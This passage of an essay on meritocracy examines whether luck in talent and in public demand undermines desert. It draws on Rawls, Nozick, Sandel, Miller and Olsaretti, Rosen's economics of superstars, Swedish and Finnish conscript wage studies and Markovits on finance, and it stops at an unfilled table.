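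But the excuse is available only to people with some trait that another technology would have rewarded, so it does not help someone who is neither clever nor strong nor good with his hands. It also does not make anyone's work needed now. The hand-loom weavers knew what power looms had done to their trade, but knowing it did not bring back their customers. Sandel and Sugden both think that the dignity of work depends on meeting other people's needs. If they are right, knowing why nobody needs his work may spare a man self-blame, but it cannot restore the dignity he got from working.

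The effect on the winners is doubtful too. Aristocrats always knew that they owed their rank to birth, and Young quotes the hymn in which God puts the rich man in his castle and the poor man at his gate. In his history, the upper classes began to doubt themselves only when people also believed that ability should count. Knowing that they were lucky seems to humble people only if they already consider luck a poor reason for privilege. A programmer who believes in reward for contribution may think just as highly of herself after recognizing her luck.

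Young's manifesto offers a different remedy, which is to judge people on several scales instead of one. On any single scale, half the population is in the bottom half. With six unrelated scales, only one person in 64 would be in the bottom half of all six. Real qualities overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but most people would still have something to be proud of, whichever qualities the technology of the day made valuable.

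The manifesto's proposal works only if nobody combines the scores into one. The World Socialist Movement's reviewer asks why sympathy and the ability to co-operate shouldn't count towards a person's intelligence rating. If they did, Britain would have a broader test but still a single ranking, and a low score might hurt more, since many people would rather be bad at algebra than unkind. The manifesto would also achieve little if money and power still went to people with high IQs. Young's workers already have a second standard, the Mythos of Muscularity, and admire athletes almost as much as the elite admires scientists, but this makes them more content to be servants.

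## Basketball stars, natural talent and public demand

Outside Young's satire, a great athlete can be far richer than almost any scientist. Sandel uses the basketball player LeBron James, who makes tens of millions of dollars a year, as an example of a man whose success depends on luck. Labaree quotes the passage in *Sandel*, a blog post about *The Tyranny of Merit*. Sandel writes that James is lucky to have his athletic gifts, and also lucky to live now, when people love basketball, rather than in Renaissance Florence, where they wanted fresco painters.

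Sandel describes two kinds of luck, in talent and in public demand for that talent, and a person can have one without the other. The world champion arm wrestler may be as good at his sport as James is at basketball, but few people would pay to watch him. A reserve on James's team plays a sport that the public will pay to watch, but he is less talented than James.

The Florence example depends less on technology than it may seem. Florentine craftsmen could easily have made a ball and a hoop, but the city lacked the game, which nobody invented until 1891, and a public that cared about it. A Florentine with James's body might never have learned that he had a gift for basketball. Technology matters more to the size of James's income, because television lets millions of people watch him at once.

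### A quarter from each spectator

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick used an earlier star, Wilt Chamberlain, to attack the idea that incomes should fit a pattern. He asks us to imagine that everyone starts with whatever share of wealth we consider just, whether equal or in proportion to merit. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Spectators drop the 25 cents into a box with his name on it and think the game well worth the price. The team sells a million tickets over the season, which leaves Chamberlain with $250,000, more than anyone else has.

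The shares no longer fit the pattern. But the spectators were entitled to their money and gave him the quarters freely, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick asks who could complain of an injustice. A government could keep the pattern only by stopping people from spending as they like, or by repeatedly taking away the money they give to others.

Nozick rejects "to each according to merit" along with other patterned principles, so the example is not a defence of rewarding talent. In his theory, people are entitled to what they acquire fairly from nature or receive freely from someone who was entitled to it, whether or not they deserve it. A further principle corrects past injustices. If the spectators had given their quarters to a lazy nephew, he would have been just as entitled to them. A meritocrat will object that the nephew does nothing for his money. Nozick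 accepts that people in a free market mostly pay those who benefit them, but he denies that justice requires it, so he would let people keep gifts, inheritances and gambling winnings.

Nozick's argument assumes that the original shares came with an unlimited right to give them away, but they might have come with a tax. If everyone knew from the start that a fifth of very large earnings would go to the poor, the spectators never had the power to give Chamberlain the $50,000 that the tax takes. Nozick considered taxes on earnings to be on a par with forced labour. This dispute is about property, and the two sides can argue it without deciding what Chamberlain deserves.

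### Rawls's argument about talent

Nozick was partly answering his Harvard colleague John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argued that letting natural talent determine people's incomes is as unfair as letting social class determine them.

1. In a free market with equal legal rights, incomes depend on what people start with, including their wealth and talents, and on the accidents that help or hinder them.
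2. Nobody deserves to be born into a rich family or a poor one, so class should not settle people's shares.
3. A society can reduce the influence of class with good schools and limits on accumulated wealth, so that people with the same ability and the same willingness to use it have similar prospects.
4. Incomes would then depend on natural ability, which nobody deserves either.
5. Effort doesn't escape the problem, because willingness to try depends partly on a happy childhood and on having abilities that make trying worthwhile.
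6. So anyone who objects to the influence of class should also object to the influence of talent.

Rawls thought talented people could justly earn more than others if the inequality improved the prospects of the worst off. He called this the *difference principle*. Suppose a society could give everyone 10, give the talented 30 and the rest 14, or give the talented 60 and the rest 12. Under the difference principle, it should choose the second arrangement, because the worst off get more than in the other two. Rawls thought the principle would also prevent equality of opportunity from producing a society like Young's, where such equality means "an equal chance to leave the less fortunate behind".

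He added that none of this is, strictly speaking, an argument for the principle. His official argument is about which rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their class, talents or generation, or whether their society was agricultural or industrial. They could not gamble on having a strong back or a quick mind, because they would not know which of them their society would pay for.

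Even so, Rawls did not think it unjust that some generations are luckier than others. Nobody can change when people are born, and in his view natural facts are neither just nor unjust, though the way institutions deal with them can be either. On this view, the gap between James and a Florentine with the same body is not unjust. The gap between James and the arm wrestler could be unjust, because they live at the same time and governments can tax one to help the other.

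### What Rawls denied

Rawls accepts that people can deserve some things, although he is often thought to have held that nobody deserves anything. When the columnist Will Wilkinson attributed that argument to him, Bertram (2004) replied in *Rawls against desert* that Rawls had not made it. Rawls does write that nobody deserves their natural abilities, and he calls the claim that we deserve our own character "problematic". But he also accepts that a losing team may have "deserved to win", because it showed more of the skills the game calls for and lost through bad luck. And he thinks that in a just society the people the law punishes have normally done something wrong.

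Rawls thought moral desert should not guide the distribution of income. He argued that a singer whose voice fades, or whose style goes out of fashion, loses income without becoming a worse person. If everyone had an equally strong sense of justice, they would have equal moral worth, but some might still earn more because their work needed costly training. Rawls also thought we must know what justice requires before we can say who is virtuous, so he compared designing an economy to reward virtue with setting up a system of property in order to punish thieves.

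These are good arguments against the belief that the rich are better people, which Bruenig attacks. They are much weaker against a meritocrat who bases desert on contribution, since he can accept that the singer deserves less money once her fans leave. To answer him, Rawls has to rely on the argument that nobody deserves their talents.

Others read Rawls as leaving room only for legitimate expectations. According to *Legitimate expectations* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, one of the most radical features of his theory is its rejection of the idea that justice means giving people what they morally deserve, at least when desert is supposed to exist before any standard of justice. On this reading, James has a right to the salary that a fair system of rules has promised him, and saying "he deserves it" can mean nothing more.

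This fits what Rawls wrote about income, but it doesn't fit the losing team, which deserved to win given the purpose of the game, though not under its rules. Rawls says that economies can go wrong in the same way, when people in favoured positions lack the abilities those positions are meant for. He could therefore say that an incompetent manager does not deserve her job but a better candidate does, which is close to the ordinary idea of hiring by merit.

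### Must talent itself be deserved?

Nozick replied that what makes us deserving need not itself be deserved "all the way down". If James must deserve his ability in order to deserve his salary for how he plays, then he must also deserve whatever made him deserve that ability, and so on back to his birth. Nobody deserves to have been born, so nobody would deserve anything, not even thanks for pulling a child out of a river. Most people would rather reject the requirement than accept that nobody deserves anything.

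He also applied the argument to Rawls's own theory. The difference principle allows extra pay for talented people when it encourages them to do useful work, so who gets the extra pay still depends on who has the talent. If undeserved talent made every inequality it helps to cause unjust, it would make these inequalities unjust too. Rawls can reasonably answer that the benefit to the poor morally justifies the extra pay. But then undeserved talent can help to produce a just inequality, and meritocrats may ask why contribution could not justify the inequality instead.

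Nozick also complained that Rawls does not mention how people choose to develop their talents. Someone with James's height and speed who never practised would not be a star. Rawls thought the capacity for effort also depends on luck, and Nozick considered this a poor view of human beings for a theory meant to protect their dignity.

Meritocrats can use these replies, but they can't also rely on Nozick's theory, which is based on entitlement rather than desert. Nozick argued that people are entitled to their talents, because having them violates nobody's rights, and to whatever others freely pay them for using those talents. In his view, this would be true even if nobody deserved anything.

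George Sher developed a different defence in *Desert* (1987). He agreed that people need not deserve everything they use, but he considered a more modest principle, on which James can deserve more than another player only if the other player could have done as much. Sher's answer concentrates on effort. Even if hard work comes more easily to some people, it does not follow that others are unable to do it. Someone who is easily distracted can put away the distractions. This seems right about many differences in effort, but it doesn't help with differences in height, because practice cannot make a shorter player as tall as James, who is about 206 centimetres.

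Another of Sher's arguments applies more directly to talent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that hiring by merit respects applicants because it considers only the skills, talents and preferences that make them who they are. It treats them as "agents whose purposeful acts can make a difference". On this view, James's ability is part of James, not a gift that some other, talentless James happened to receive. This is a good reason for a coach to choose players by ability, but it doesn't determine how much the coach should pay them.

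Moriarty (2002) argued in *Desert and Distributive Justice in A Theory of Justice* that Nozick's and Sher's criticisms fail because both misunderstood Rawls's view of desert, though Moriarty offered a criticism of his own. If Rawls never claimed that the grounds of desert must be deserved, refuting that claim does not refute him. The refutation still matters for the contingency argument, because many people who cite Rawls against meritocracy rely on that claim.

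*Is Desert in the Details?* describes an experiment testing the prediction that people would be more likely to think luck undermines desert when the question was abstract than when it was about a particular individual. The results supported the prediction. Rawls writes in general terms about "the distribution of natural assets", while Nozick writes about a particular man spectators were excited to see, so some of the force of each argument may come from how it is presented.

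### Punishment and pay

Rawls's readers have also asked why desert should matter in a courtroom but not in an economy. He answers that the two institutions have different purposes. Criminal law forbids acts that it would be better if nobody committed, so punishment normally falls on people who have acted badly. High wages exist to cover the cost of training and to draw people to where others need them, and a person can respond to this incentive without being especially good.

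Moriarty (2003), in *Against the Asymmetry of Desert*, finds this difference in treatment strange on its face. If people should get the punishment they deserve, he asks, why shouldn't they get the benefits they deserve? He rejects four possible justifications for the difference but allows that someone may find a better one.

Samuel Scheffler has defended Rawls by arguing that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person, whereas a just share of income depends on facts about other people. A burglar's guilt is the same however many other burglars there are, but a fair share of a harvest depends on how much there is to divide and what the others did. Thomas Hurka replies in *Desert: Individualistic and Holistic* (2003) that desert can also be comparative. For example, Aristotle's rule says that people should receive shares in proportion to their merit. If Lane should get twice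 what Rory gets under this rule, that is a claim about desert, and it depends on facts about both of them.

Hurka's reply preserves comparative desert but does not complete the case for James's salary. Justifying the ratio between two people's pay requires a ratio between their contributions, and the market's ratio depends on how many spectators each can reach. In a later paper, *Smilansky, Arneson, and the Asymmetry of Desert*, Moriarty (2013) accepts that desert cannot play the same role in distribution as in punishment, partly because of the consequences of trying to give it that role, but maintains that it can still play an important role in distribution.

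### How broadcasting makes a superstar

In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why people at the top of some professions earn so much more than people who are nearly as good. A performer's revenue is the ticket price multiplied by the size of the audience, and Rosen showed that a small advantage in quality can raise both.

Listeners spend time as well as money on a concert. If an evening of a listener's time is worth $8 to her, a free concert still costs her $8. Singers who compete for the same listeners must offer the same value for this total cost, or the listeners will go elsewhere. So the price a singer can charge is

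p = v × q − s

where q is the quality of the singing, v is what listeners will give up for each unit of quality, and s is the value of their time. Suppose that v is $1. A singer of quality 10 can charge $2 and a singer of quality 11 can charge $3. The better singer is only 10% better but charges 50% more, because the evening takes the same time whoever sings.

A higher price also makes it worth performing for more people, even if that means hiring a bigger hall or singing on more nights. Suppose that in concert halls each dollar on the ticket price makes it worthwhile to serve another 100 listeners. Broadcasting then makes large audiences cheap to reach, and the figure rises to 100,000. Because every good singer can now reach many more people, good singing is less scarce, and v falls from $1 to 85 cents. (All of these numbers are invented.)

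| Quality | Price in halls | Audience in halls | Takings in halls | Price when broadcast | Audience when broadcast | Takings when broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $1.00 | 100 | $100 | none | 0 | $0 |
| 10 | $2.00 | 200 | $400 | $0.50 | 50,000 | $25,000 |
| 11 | $3.00 | 300 | $900 | $1.35 | 135,000 | $182,250 |

In the halls, the best singer took in a little over twice as much as the next best. With broadcasting, she takes in more than seven times as much, although none of the three singers has become any better or worse. The singer of quality 9 can no longer make a living from singing, because at the new rate an evening of her singing is worth $7.65, less than the $8 at which listeners value the evening itself.

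This can happen because listeners can't put together a great performance from several mediocre ones, whereas an employer can replace one fast bricklayer with two slow ones. In the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) argues that nobody can combine many workers into one "super-worker" for such jobs, so wages need not be proportional to skill. The economist Glenn Loury (2026) adds that the top singer may also get record deals, airplay and the best concert venues, which the second-best singer might not get.

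Rosen's model does not fit every market with stars. Perri (2012) argues in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* that a few sellers can take most of the earnings even without the conditions Rosen described, and that small differences in quality do not always lead to large differences in income.

It is also unclear how much better the stars are. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, notes that economists disagree about how talent and success in the arts are related. Rosen thought that stars are more talented than their rivals, though not by nearly as much as their incomes suggest. In Adler's theory, stars may be no more talented than their rivals. People enjoy music more when they know the artist well and can discuss the artist with others, so they benefit from choosing someone who is already popular. If slightly more people happen to know one singer at the start, her popularity can grow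 until she becomes a star. William Hamlen tested Rosen's idea on popular singers using a physical measure of voice quality. He found that better voices sold more records, but that sales rose proportionally much less than quality did. That counts against the claim that small differences in voice lead to much larger differences in record sales, although a voice is only part of what makes a singer good.

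This kind of accident is less likely to decide which basketball players become stars, since everyone can see who scores. But the league's popularity may have snowballed in the way Adler describes, because fans want to watch what their friends watch. Arm wrestling may be less popular because it didn't attract enough fans early on.

### Does luck in demand cancel desert?

David Miller thinks people can deserve market rewards for satisfying other people's actual wants. He measures a contribution by what consumers would pay for it. A spectator who would have paid up to a dollar to see Chamberlain but pays only 25 cents is 75 cents better off, a gain economists call *consumer surplus*. A million such spectators would gain $750,000 in total, three times what Chamberlain receives.

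Seen this way, Rosen's model is less of a problem for meritocrats than it first appears. The best singer gives each of her 135,000 listeners one more unit of quality than the next best singer would, and each unit is worth 85 cents. Across all her listeners, this small advantage is worth about $115,000, or nearly three-quarters of the gap between the two singers' takings. If Adler is right about a particular star, this defence fails for her, because her listeners would have been as happy with someone else, provided that their friends had listened to that person too.

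Miller doesn't deny that James is lucky to live when he does. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), he distinguishes luck that affects a performance from luck in getting the chance to perform. A player deserves less credit for his points if a gust of wind carries a bad shot into the basket, but he can still deserve credit for playing well even if he was lucky to be born in a country with basketball courts. Miller thinks this second kind of luck is in the background of everything anyone achieves, and that we should usually ignore it unless it plainly distorts how people's achievements compare.

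In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti argues that desert can justify inequality only if people had a fair opportunity to become more or less deserving, and that market rewards do not meet this condition. The market value of someone's work depends on what other people happen to want and how many others offer the same thing, neither of which the worker controls. If the arm wrestler trained as hard as James and became as good, he had no fair chance to produce anything as valuable. Paying James more because his contribution is worth more would then reward an advantage he did nothing to bring about.

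Miller and Olsaretti disagree about whether desert depends only on what people did, or also on what they had the chance to do. Suppose two equally brave and skilful firefighters are posted to different towns, one with many fires and one with none. The first saves six lives and receives a medal. It would be odd to give the second a medal for the lives she would have saved, which supports Miller. But if the fire service paid its staff by the number of lives they saved, the second could fairly complain that her income depended on her posting, which supports Olsaretti. Miller might reply that both firefighters satisfy a want, because towns want firefighters to stand ready even when there are no fires. This reply doesn't extend to arm wrestlers, because nobody wants them to stand ready.

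Workers also have more control over whether their skills are in demand in some cases than in others. A gifted teenager in 1995 could see that basketball paid better than arm wrestling. If he could have become good at either and chose the one that more people wanted to watch, he can take some credit for that choice. The hand-loom weavers of 1800 had no comparable warning that technology would devalue their skill. People with only one marketable talent have little choice even when they can predict demand. The objection that incomes depend on luck in demand is therefore strongest when technology changes the value of a skill after people have spent years learning it.

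Luck in public demand may be a more serious problem for meritocrats than luck in talent. Sher can say that James's ability is part of who James is, but nobody can say this of the public's love of basketball. If desert must rest on facts about the person, the best candidates are James's skill and how he uses it, and these would be the same if television had never existed. To argue that James's skill makes him deserve his salary, a meritocrat must count the audience as part of what he contributes, though other people built the audience and the cameras.

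### A race that might have been a swimming contest

Defenders of market rewards often compare them with sporting prizes. Suppose a town holds a running race, and the fastest runner wins a medal. The runner deserves the medal even though someone else would have won if the town had held a swimming contest instead. Similarly, it seems that James can deserve his income even though Florence would have rewarded a painter.

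The comparison does show that a reward can be deserved even though another reward might have been offered instead. The medal is for the fastest runner, and she was the fastest, whatever would have happened in a swimming race. The best swimmer has no complaint against her, and can reasonably hope for a swimming contest next year.

The comparison with a race works much less well for incomes, partly because a race can show who deserves to win but not how much the winner should be paid. If a sponsor raises the prize from $100 to $1 million the night before, the winner is no more deserving of victory than she was already, and nothing about her running explains why she should get the extra $999,900. Similarly, basketball can show that James is better than the reserve, but not how many times the reserve's salary he should receive.

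Another difference between medals and money is that a runner's medal takes nothing from a swimmer, while an income is a claim on goods that everyone wants. If runners are rich and swimmers are poor, the runners can outbid the swimmers for houses near good schools. Racing is also optional, whereas most people have to take part in the economy to eat, so they have a stronger interest in whether economic competition suits their abilities.

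In one respect, though, the economy gives winners a better claim than the race does. The town may have chosen running over swimming by tossing a coin, but employers and customers usually want one skill more than another because it does more for them. If the town needed a message carried over a mountain, it would have good reason to reward the runner rather than the swimmer, and the runner could say she deserved the money for delivering it. Knight's complaint that prices reflect the wants of people with money weakens this defence in real markets. The complaint has less force in Nozick's example if everyone starts with an equal share, because each spectator then has the same number of quarters to spend.

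The theories disagree about how much a talented person should be paid. Suppose Chamberlain earns $250,000 for a season he would have played for $50,000, because his next best job paid less than that. The other $200,000 is economic rent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic example of a man who controls a wild orchard and charges people to pick the fruit, though the trees would bear it whether or not anyone paid him. Meritocrats object to his income because he contributes nothing. Chamberlain's rent is harder for them to classify, since he does contribute but would have contributed just as much for less. Rawls would let the state tax away the $200,000 if that helped the worst off, while Nozick would say the tax violated Chamberlain's rights. Someone who follows Miller can say that Chamberlain deserves the whole sum for the pleasure he gave, but would then have to explain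 why someone equally talented in 1890, before basketball was invented, deserved nothing.

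## Swedish conscripts and the changing pay for the same test scores

It is hard to measure a star's talent separately from the money it brings in. The evidence is better for more ordinary work, because the Swedish army assessed almost every young man in the country long before anyone knew what he would earn. Economists can compare what employers paid men with the same scores in different years.

### What the army measured

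From 1969 to 2000, nearly all Swedish men took an enlistment examination at 18 or 19. In *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022), Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues matched the results to wage records for 1992 to 2013. One part of the examination tested reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical understanding. In the other, a psychologist interviewed each man for 25 minutes, rated his social maturity, perseverance, drive and tolerance of stress, and tried to identify anyone who could not function in a group (as described in a 2018 version of the paper). Economists call such personal and social traits noncognitive skills, to distinguish them from the cognitive skills measured in the first part.

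The two kinds of skill overlap only partly. Librarians did well on the test but poorly in the interview. Salesmen and firefighters had middling test scores but did well in the interview, and doctors did well in both.

Each man got a mark from 1 to 9 for each part. The marks have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the economists report their results in standard deviations.

### The wage equation

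For each year, Edin and colleagues took men aged 38 to 42 and estimated

ln(wage) = α + b × C + d × N + error

where C is the test score and N the interview score, both in standard deviations above or below the average for men born in the same year. The term α covers age and the general level of wages. The coefficients b and d are the *returns* to the two skills. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the wage, a value of 0.12 for b means that a man one standard deviation higher on the test earns about 12% more than another man with the same interview score. The army recorded C and N some twenty years earlier, so they cannot change, but b and d can differ from year to year.

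In the private sector, the return to the interview score doubled from about 0.07 in 1992 to 0.14 in 2013. The return to the test score stayed between 0.11 and 0.13 and fell by almost 0.02 after 2000.

Suppose Arne got 7 on the test and 3 in the interview, and Bertil got 3 and 7. Each is one standard deviation above average in one skill and one below in the other. With b at 0.12 throughout, the middle of its range, their scores change their log wages by these amounts:

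| | 1992 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Arne | 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05 | 0.12 − 0.14 = −0.02 |
| Bertil | −0.12 + 0.07 = −0.05 | −0.12 + 0.14 = 0.02 |

At 1992 rates, Arne earns a little over 10% more than Bertil. At 2013 rates, Bertil earns about 4% more than Arne.

These coefficients describe men of about 40 in each year, so the table compares two pairs of men with the same scores. But the return to the interview score also rose in the 1990s for men aged 33 to 37 and 43 to 47. A man born in 1960 passed through all three age groups during the study, so the change happened within careers as well as between generations.

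A conscript's recorded score stays the same even if his character changes. A shy conscript may be a confident manager at 40, but the equation would still use his score from conscription. A short interview is also a rough measure of character. Edin and colleagues adjusted their estimates for this error, using earlier research on how closely brothers' scores agree, and the trends remained when they let the size of the error vary over time.

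The increase in the return to noncognitive skill went almost entirely to white-collar workers, and was largest at the top of the wage distribution. Women did not take the examination, but their earnings return to noncognitive skill also rose, by 4 to 5 percentage points, according to estimates based on their brothers' scores in the online appendix to the published paper (2020). The appendix also has results for men aged 41 and 42 up to 2017. By then the return to noncognitive skill had levelled off, while the return to cognitive skill was still falling.

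### Finland, the United States and Britain

The Swedish interview produced one mark for several traits. Finland's army gave its conscripts a 218-statement personality questionnaire, which let Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, measure such traits separately. They studied the earnings of about 480,000 men at ages 36 to 39, between 2001 and 2015. The return to cognitive skill fell from 18 log points to 13. (For small differences, a log point is close to 1%.) The return to extraversion, measured by sociability and energy, rose from 2.5 to 7.5. The return to conscientiousness, which covers dutifulness, deliberation and striving for achievement, stayed at about 5.

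Conscientiousness is the closest of these traits to a habit of hard work, so the Finnish results weaken the case that the market is learning to reward effort. Conscientious men earned more because they stayed in education longer, and they earned no more than other men with the same schooling.

In Finland, extraversion mainly helped low earners find and keep work, whereas in Sweden the biggest gains went to men near the top. Part of this difference arises because the Finnish figures start in 2001, after the steepest Swedish increase. Still, an explanation that fits Swedish managers may not fit Finnish men at risk of unemployment.

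In the United States, Castex and Dechter (2014), in *The Changing Roles of Education and Ability in Wage Determination*, compared people aged 18 to 28 in the 1980s with those of the same age in the 2000s. Both groups had taken the armed forces' aptitude tests. The return to schooling rose, but the return to cognitive ability fell. The paper puts the fall at 30% to 50%, but its abstract says that ability had a 30% to 50% larger effect in the 1980s, which would make the fall 23% to 33%.

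The younger Americans took the tests on a computer at ages 12 to 17, and the older ones took them on paper at 15 to 23. Castex and Dechter adjusted the scores for these differences. The economist Sergio Urzúa and co-authors raise a more serious objection, that the distribution of skills changed between the two groups. They find that this change explains the apparent fall in returns, especially for white men. One standard deviation may have represented a different amount of ability in each group. The objection is weaker for Sweden, where the spread of raw test scores hardly changed and the raw scores gave much the same trend.

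David Deming's 2017 study used the same American surveys and found that the return to social skills had risen. His measures were rougher than the Swedish interview. They included how sociable people said they were and whether they had joined clubs and sports teams at school, and they differed between the two groups. He argued that social skills make teamwork easier. The Swedish results also show a rising return to social skills, and jobs with many social tasks came to pay better in Sweden. But once Edin and colleagues allowed for how much abstract work a job involved, men with good interview scores had not gained more in the most social jobs than elsewhere. Deming found the same in America. These findings are a little surprising if teamwork explains the rising return.

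The British evidence concerns computers more directly. In *Equalizer or amplifier?*, Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that a crane narrows the difference between a strong worker and a weak one, whereas a hammer widens it. They compare white people born in Britain in 1940–54, 1955–69 and 1970–84. The oldest group had little exposure to computers at work. From the oldest group to the youngest, graduates became more productive relative to people who had only finished school, but within each level of education, the most able third lost some of their advantage over the least able third.

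These results come from a model by Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella (2026), in *College, cognitive ability, and socioeconomic disadvantage*. Within a group of people of similar ability, it relates graduates' pay to other people's pay as follows:

pay ratio = t × (G/S)^(−1/e)

Here G is the number of graduates, S is the number of workers who only finished school, t is how productive technology makes graduates relative to the others, and e measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. As an invented example, let e be 2. If there is one graduate for every four other workers and t is 0.75, graduates earn 1.5 times as much as the others. If technology then raises t to 1, but there are now four graduates for every nine other workers, graduates still earn 1.5 times as much. Something like this happened in Britain, where the share of young people in higher education rose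 from 5% in 1960 to 43% in 2007. Technology favoured graduates, but the average premium for a degree stayed flat, rising for the less able and falling for the most able.

The model's weak point is t, which is calculated from wages after allowing for the number of workers. It can therefore include the effects of anything else that changed wages, such as a change in what universities teach. Bigoni and colleagues accept that their trends reflect cultural and economic changes as well as computers, and that evidence from one country is not enough.

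In both Britain and the United States, therefore, education gained value while measured ability lost some. Bigoni and colleagues cite a 2025 American study by Lochner, Park and Shin that found falling returns to skills that education records do not capture. Other studies fit this pattern less well, because they found that pay became more unequal among people with the same education. The Swedish results suggest one way to reconcile these findings, since rising pay for social skills can widen the gaps between graduates even as falling pay for intelligence narrows them.

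### Technology, trade and sorting

Pay for a trait can rise because employers want more of it or because fewer people have it. If employers want more of it, jobs where the trait's pay rises should also attract more people who have it, whereas if fewer people have it, they should become scarcer in those jobs. Edin and colleagues found that between 1995 and 2010, the return to noncognitive skill, relative to cognitive skill, rose by 2.4 percentage points more in the most abstract occupations than in the least abstract ones. Men in the most abstract occupations also came to have better interview scores relative to their test scores. This suggests that demand rose, but only weakly, because the correlation across all occupations between the change in relative pay and the change in relative skill is only 0.03 in the published version's appendix.

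The supply of cognitive skills probably affected the pay for them. Hermo, Paallysaho and colleagues (2022) also used the Swedish enlistment tests, and found that logical reasoning improved as the pay for it fell. When more people reason well, the skill is less scarce, so pay for it can fall even if technology doesn't change. For vocabulary, scores and pay both fell. The smaller supply should have raised pay, so employers' demand for vocabulary must have fallen too.

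The return to noncognitive skill rose by 5.2 percentage points between 1995 and 2010. Only about 1.6 points of this came from differences between firms, such as sociable men working for better-paying employers. Splitting the same rise by occupation instead attributes 2.7 points to differences between occupations and 2.5 to differences among men in the same occupation. Arne could therefore have fallen behind a colleague in pay without either of them changing jobs.

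Schooling does not explain the Swedish shift either, since the link between men's scores and their years of education barely changed. But the value of a degree rose in the 1990s and fell back after 2000 as the number of graduates grew.

The remaining possible explanations are trade and technology. Edin and colleagues compared jobs that firms could easily move abroad with jobs they could not, in industries where imports of parts and materials had grown quickly or slowly. They made a similar comparison for investment in information technology, using more and less abstract jobs. Both appeared to raise the return to noncognitive skill relative to cognitive skill. In heavily exposed industries, the extra rise was about half a percentage point for jobs one standard deviation easier to move abroad, and 0.9 points for jobs one standard deviation more abstract.

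The estimate for technology is larger but less certain, falling just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the economists examined both causes together in manufacturing, the effect of trade remained, but the effect of technology was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Both estimates compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so neither measures what share of the national increase trade or technology caused. The two causes are also hard to separate, because cheap communication makes it easier to run a factory in another country.

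Researchers also disagree about the direction of technology's effect. Edin and colleagues suggest that computers took over some work that used to need high cognitive skill. Castex and Dechter think ability is most valuable when work is changing quickly, and that it lost value in America because technical progress slowed in the late 1990s. Faster progress should therefore reduce the return to cognitive skill on the first view and increase it on the second. The Swedish return rose in the late 1990s and fell after 2000, which fits either account. For Finland, Izadi mentions new service jobs and teamwork but calls the root cause "still an open question" in *Extroversion has become more valued in the labour market*, a summary by VATT, the Finnish research institute where he works.

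So technology is a plausible cause of these changes, but nobody has established how much of them it explains. The contingency argument can still hold if other causes contributed, because a man whose traits lose value because of foreign competition or a glut of graduates is no more responsible for his loss than one whose traits lose value because of computers. It would then be an argument about markets in general, with technology as one example.

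### What intelligence is still worth

None of these studies found that intelligence had become close to worthless. In Finland, an extra standard deviation of cognitive skill still brought about 14% more pay in 2015, which was more than extraversion did. The figures from Hermo and colleagues imply that a Swede at the 75th percentile in logical reasoning once earned about 27% more over a lifetime than one at the 25th, and later about 22% more. The weavers lost far more. In these countries a second trait gained value alongside intelligence, whereas Bruenig imagines one trait replacing another as the main indicator of merit.

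The wage equation also helps put in proportion his complaint that people think the clever are owed twenty times the income of others. With b at its 2013 value of 0.12, a Swedish man with the highest mark on the cognitive test earns about 62% more than one with the lowest mark and the same interview score. If he also has the highest interview mark and the other man has the lowest, he earns nearly three times as much. Swedish wages are unusually equal, and these figures exclude income from property and business ownership. But a twentyfold gap is so much larger that most of it must come from something other than the general market price of the abilities the army measured.

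## Bank loan officers and elite financiers

In the 1960s David Rockefeller, who chaired Chase Manhattan Bank, earned about 50 times as much as a bank teller. By 2020 Jamie Dimon, who runs its successor, JPMorgan Chase, earned more than 1,000 times as much, according to Markovits's *The Human Resource Curse* (2021). The traits that the Swedish army measured could not explain a gap this large.

Daniel Markovits, a law professor at Yale, accepts in *The Meritocracy Trap* (2019) that new technology has made the best-trained workers enormously productive. But he thinks they do not deserve their incomes, because the technology developed to suit the expensive training that rich families buy for their children.

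### From loan officers to traders

His main example is the home mortgage. In the mid-twentieth century, American banks employed many college-educated loan officers, who earned good but not extravagant salaries. A bank that kept the loans it made lost money when borrowers failed to repay, so it needed officers who could judge borrowers well.

Securitisation changed this. A financial firm buys thousands of mortgages, pools them, and sells investors shares of the repayments. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 loans of $100,000 each, and traders expect 20 borrowers to default, at a loss of $40,000 per loan. The expected loss is $800,000, or 0.8% of the pool. Investors can allow for this by paying slightly less, without anyone needing to know which 20 borrowers will default. As Markovits told the interviewer Andy Fitch, securitisation can correct later for mistakes about individual loans. The important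 judgement is now about the whole pool, including the chance that many borrowers will default at once.

A few highly trained traders can do this for a vast number of loans. The loan officers who deal with borrowers mostly fill in forms for a machine to score. Securitisation therefore complements the traders' skill and substitutes for the loan officers'.

Loan officers may have lost their discretion partly because it made loans harder to securitise. Bhidé (2017) argues that lenders make large-scale securitisation easier when they limit the information their staff use to assess borrowers. A loan officer's private knowledge helped a bank that kept its loans, but a buyer might suspect the bank of using it to sell the bad loans and keep the good ones. Bhidé compares loans with shares, which people are more willing to buy when insider trading rules discourage other shareholders from seeking confidential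 information.

Markovits also argues that skilled people became available before banks adopted the new methods of finance. The mathematics of valuing risky claims goes back to the seventeenth century, and much of modern portfolio theory existed by the middle of the twentieth, but banks put it to systematic use only later. By then the United States had won the space race and relations with the Soviet Union had eased, which left more physicists and engineers than universities and the arms industry needed, and banks hired them as traders.

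He thinks something similar happened in management. Mid-century firms divided the work of running a company among many middle managers, so even a bad chief executive could do little harm. Firms later removed most of those managers and left the important decisions to a few executives, whose choices now matter a great deal.

### Pay and education in finance since 1909

The best long-run evidence on finance comes from *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012), which compares the industry with the rest of the American private sector outside farming.

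| Period | Average pay in finance | Pay compared with similarly educated workers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
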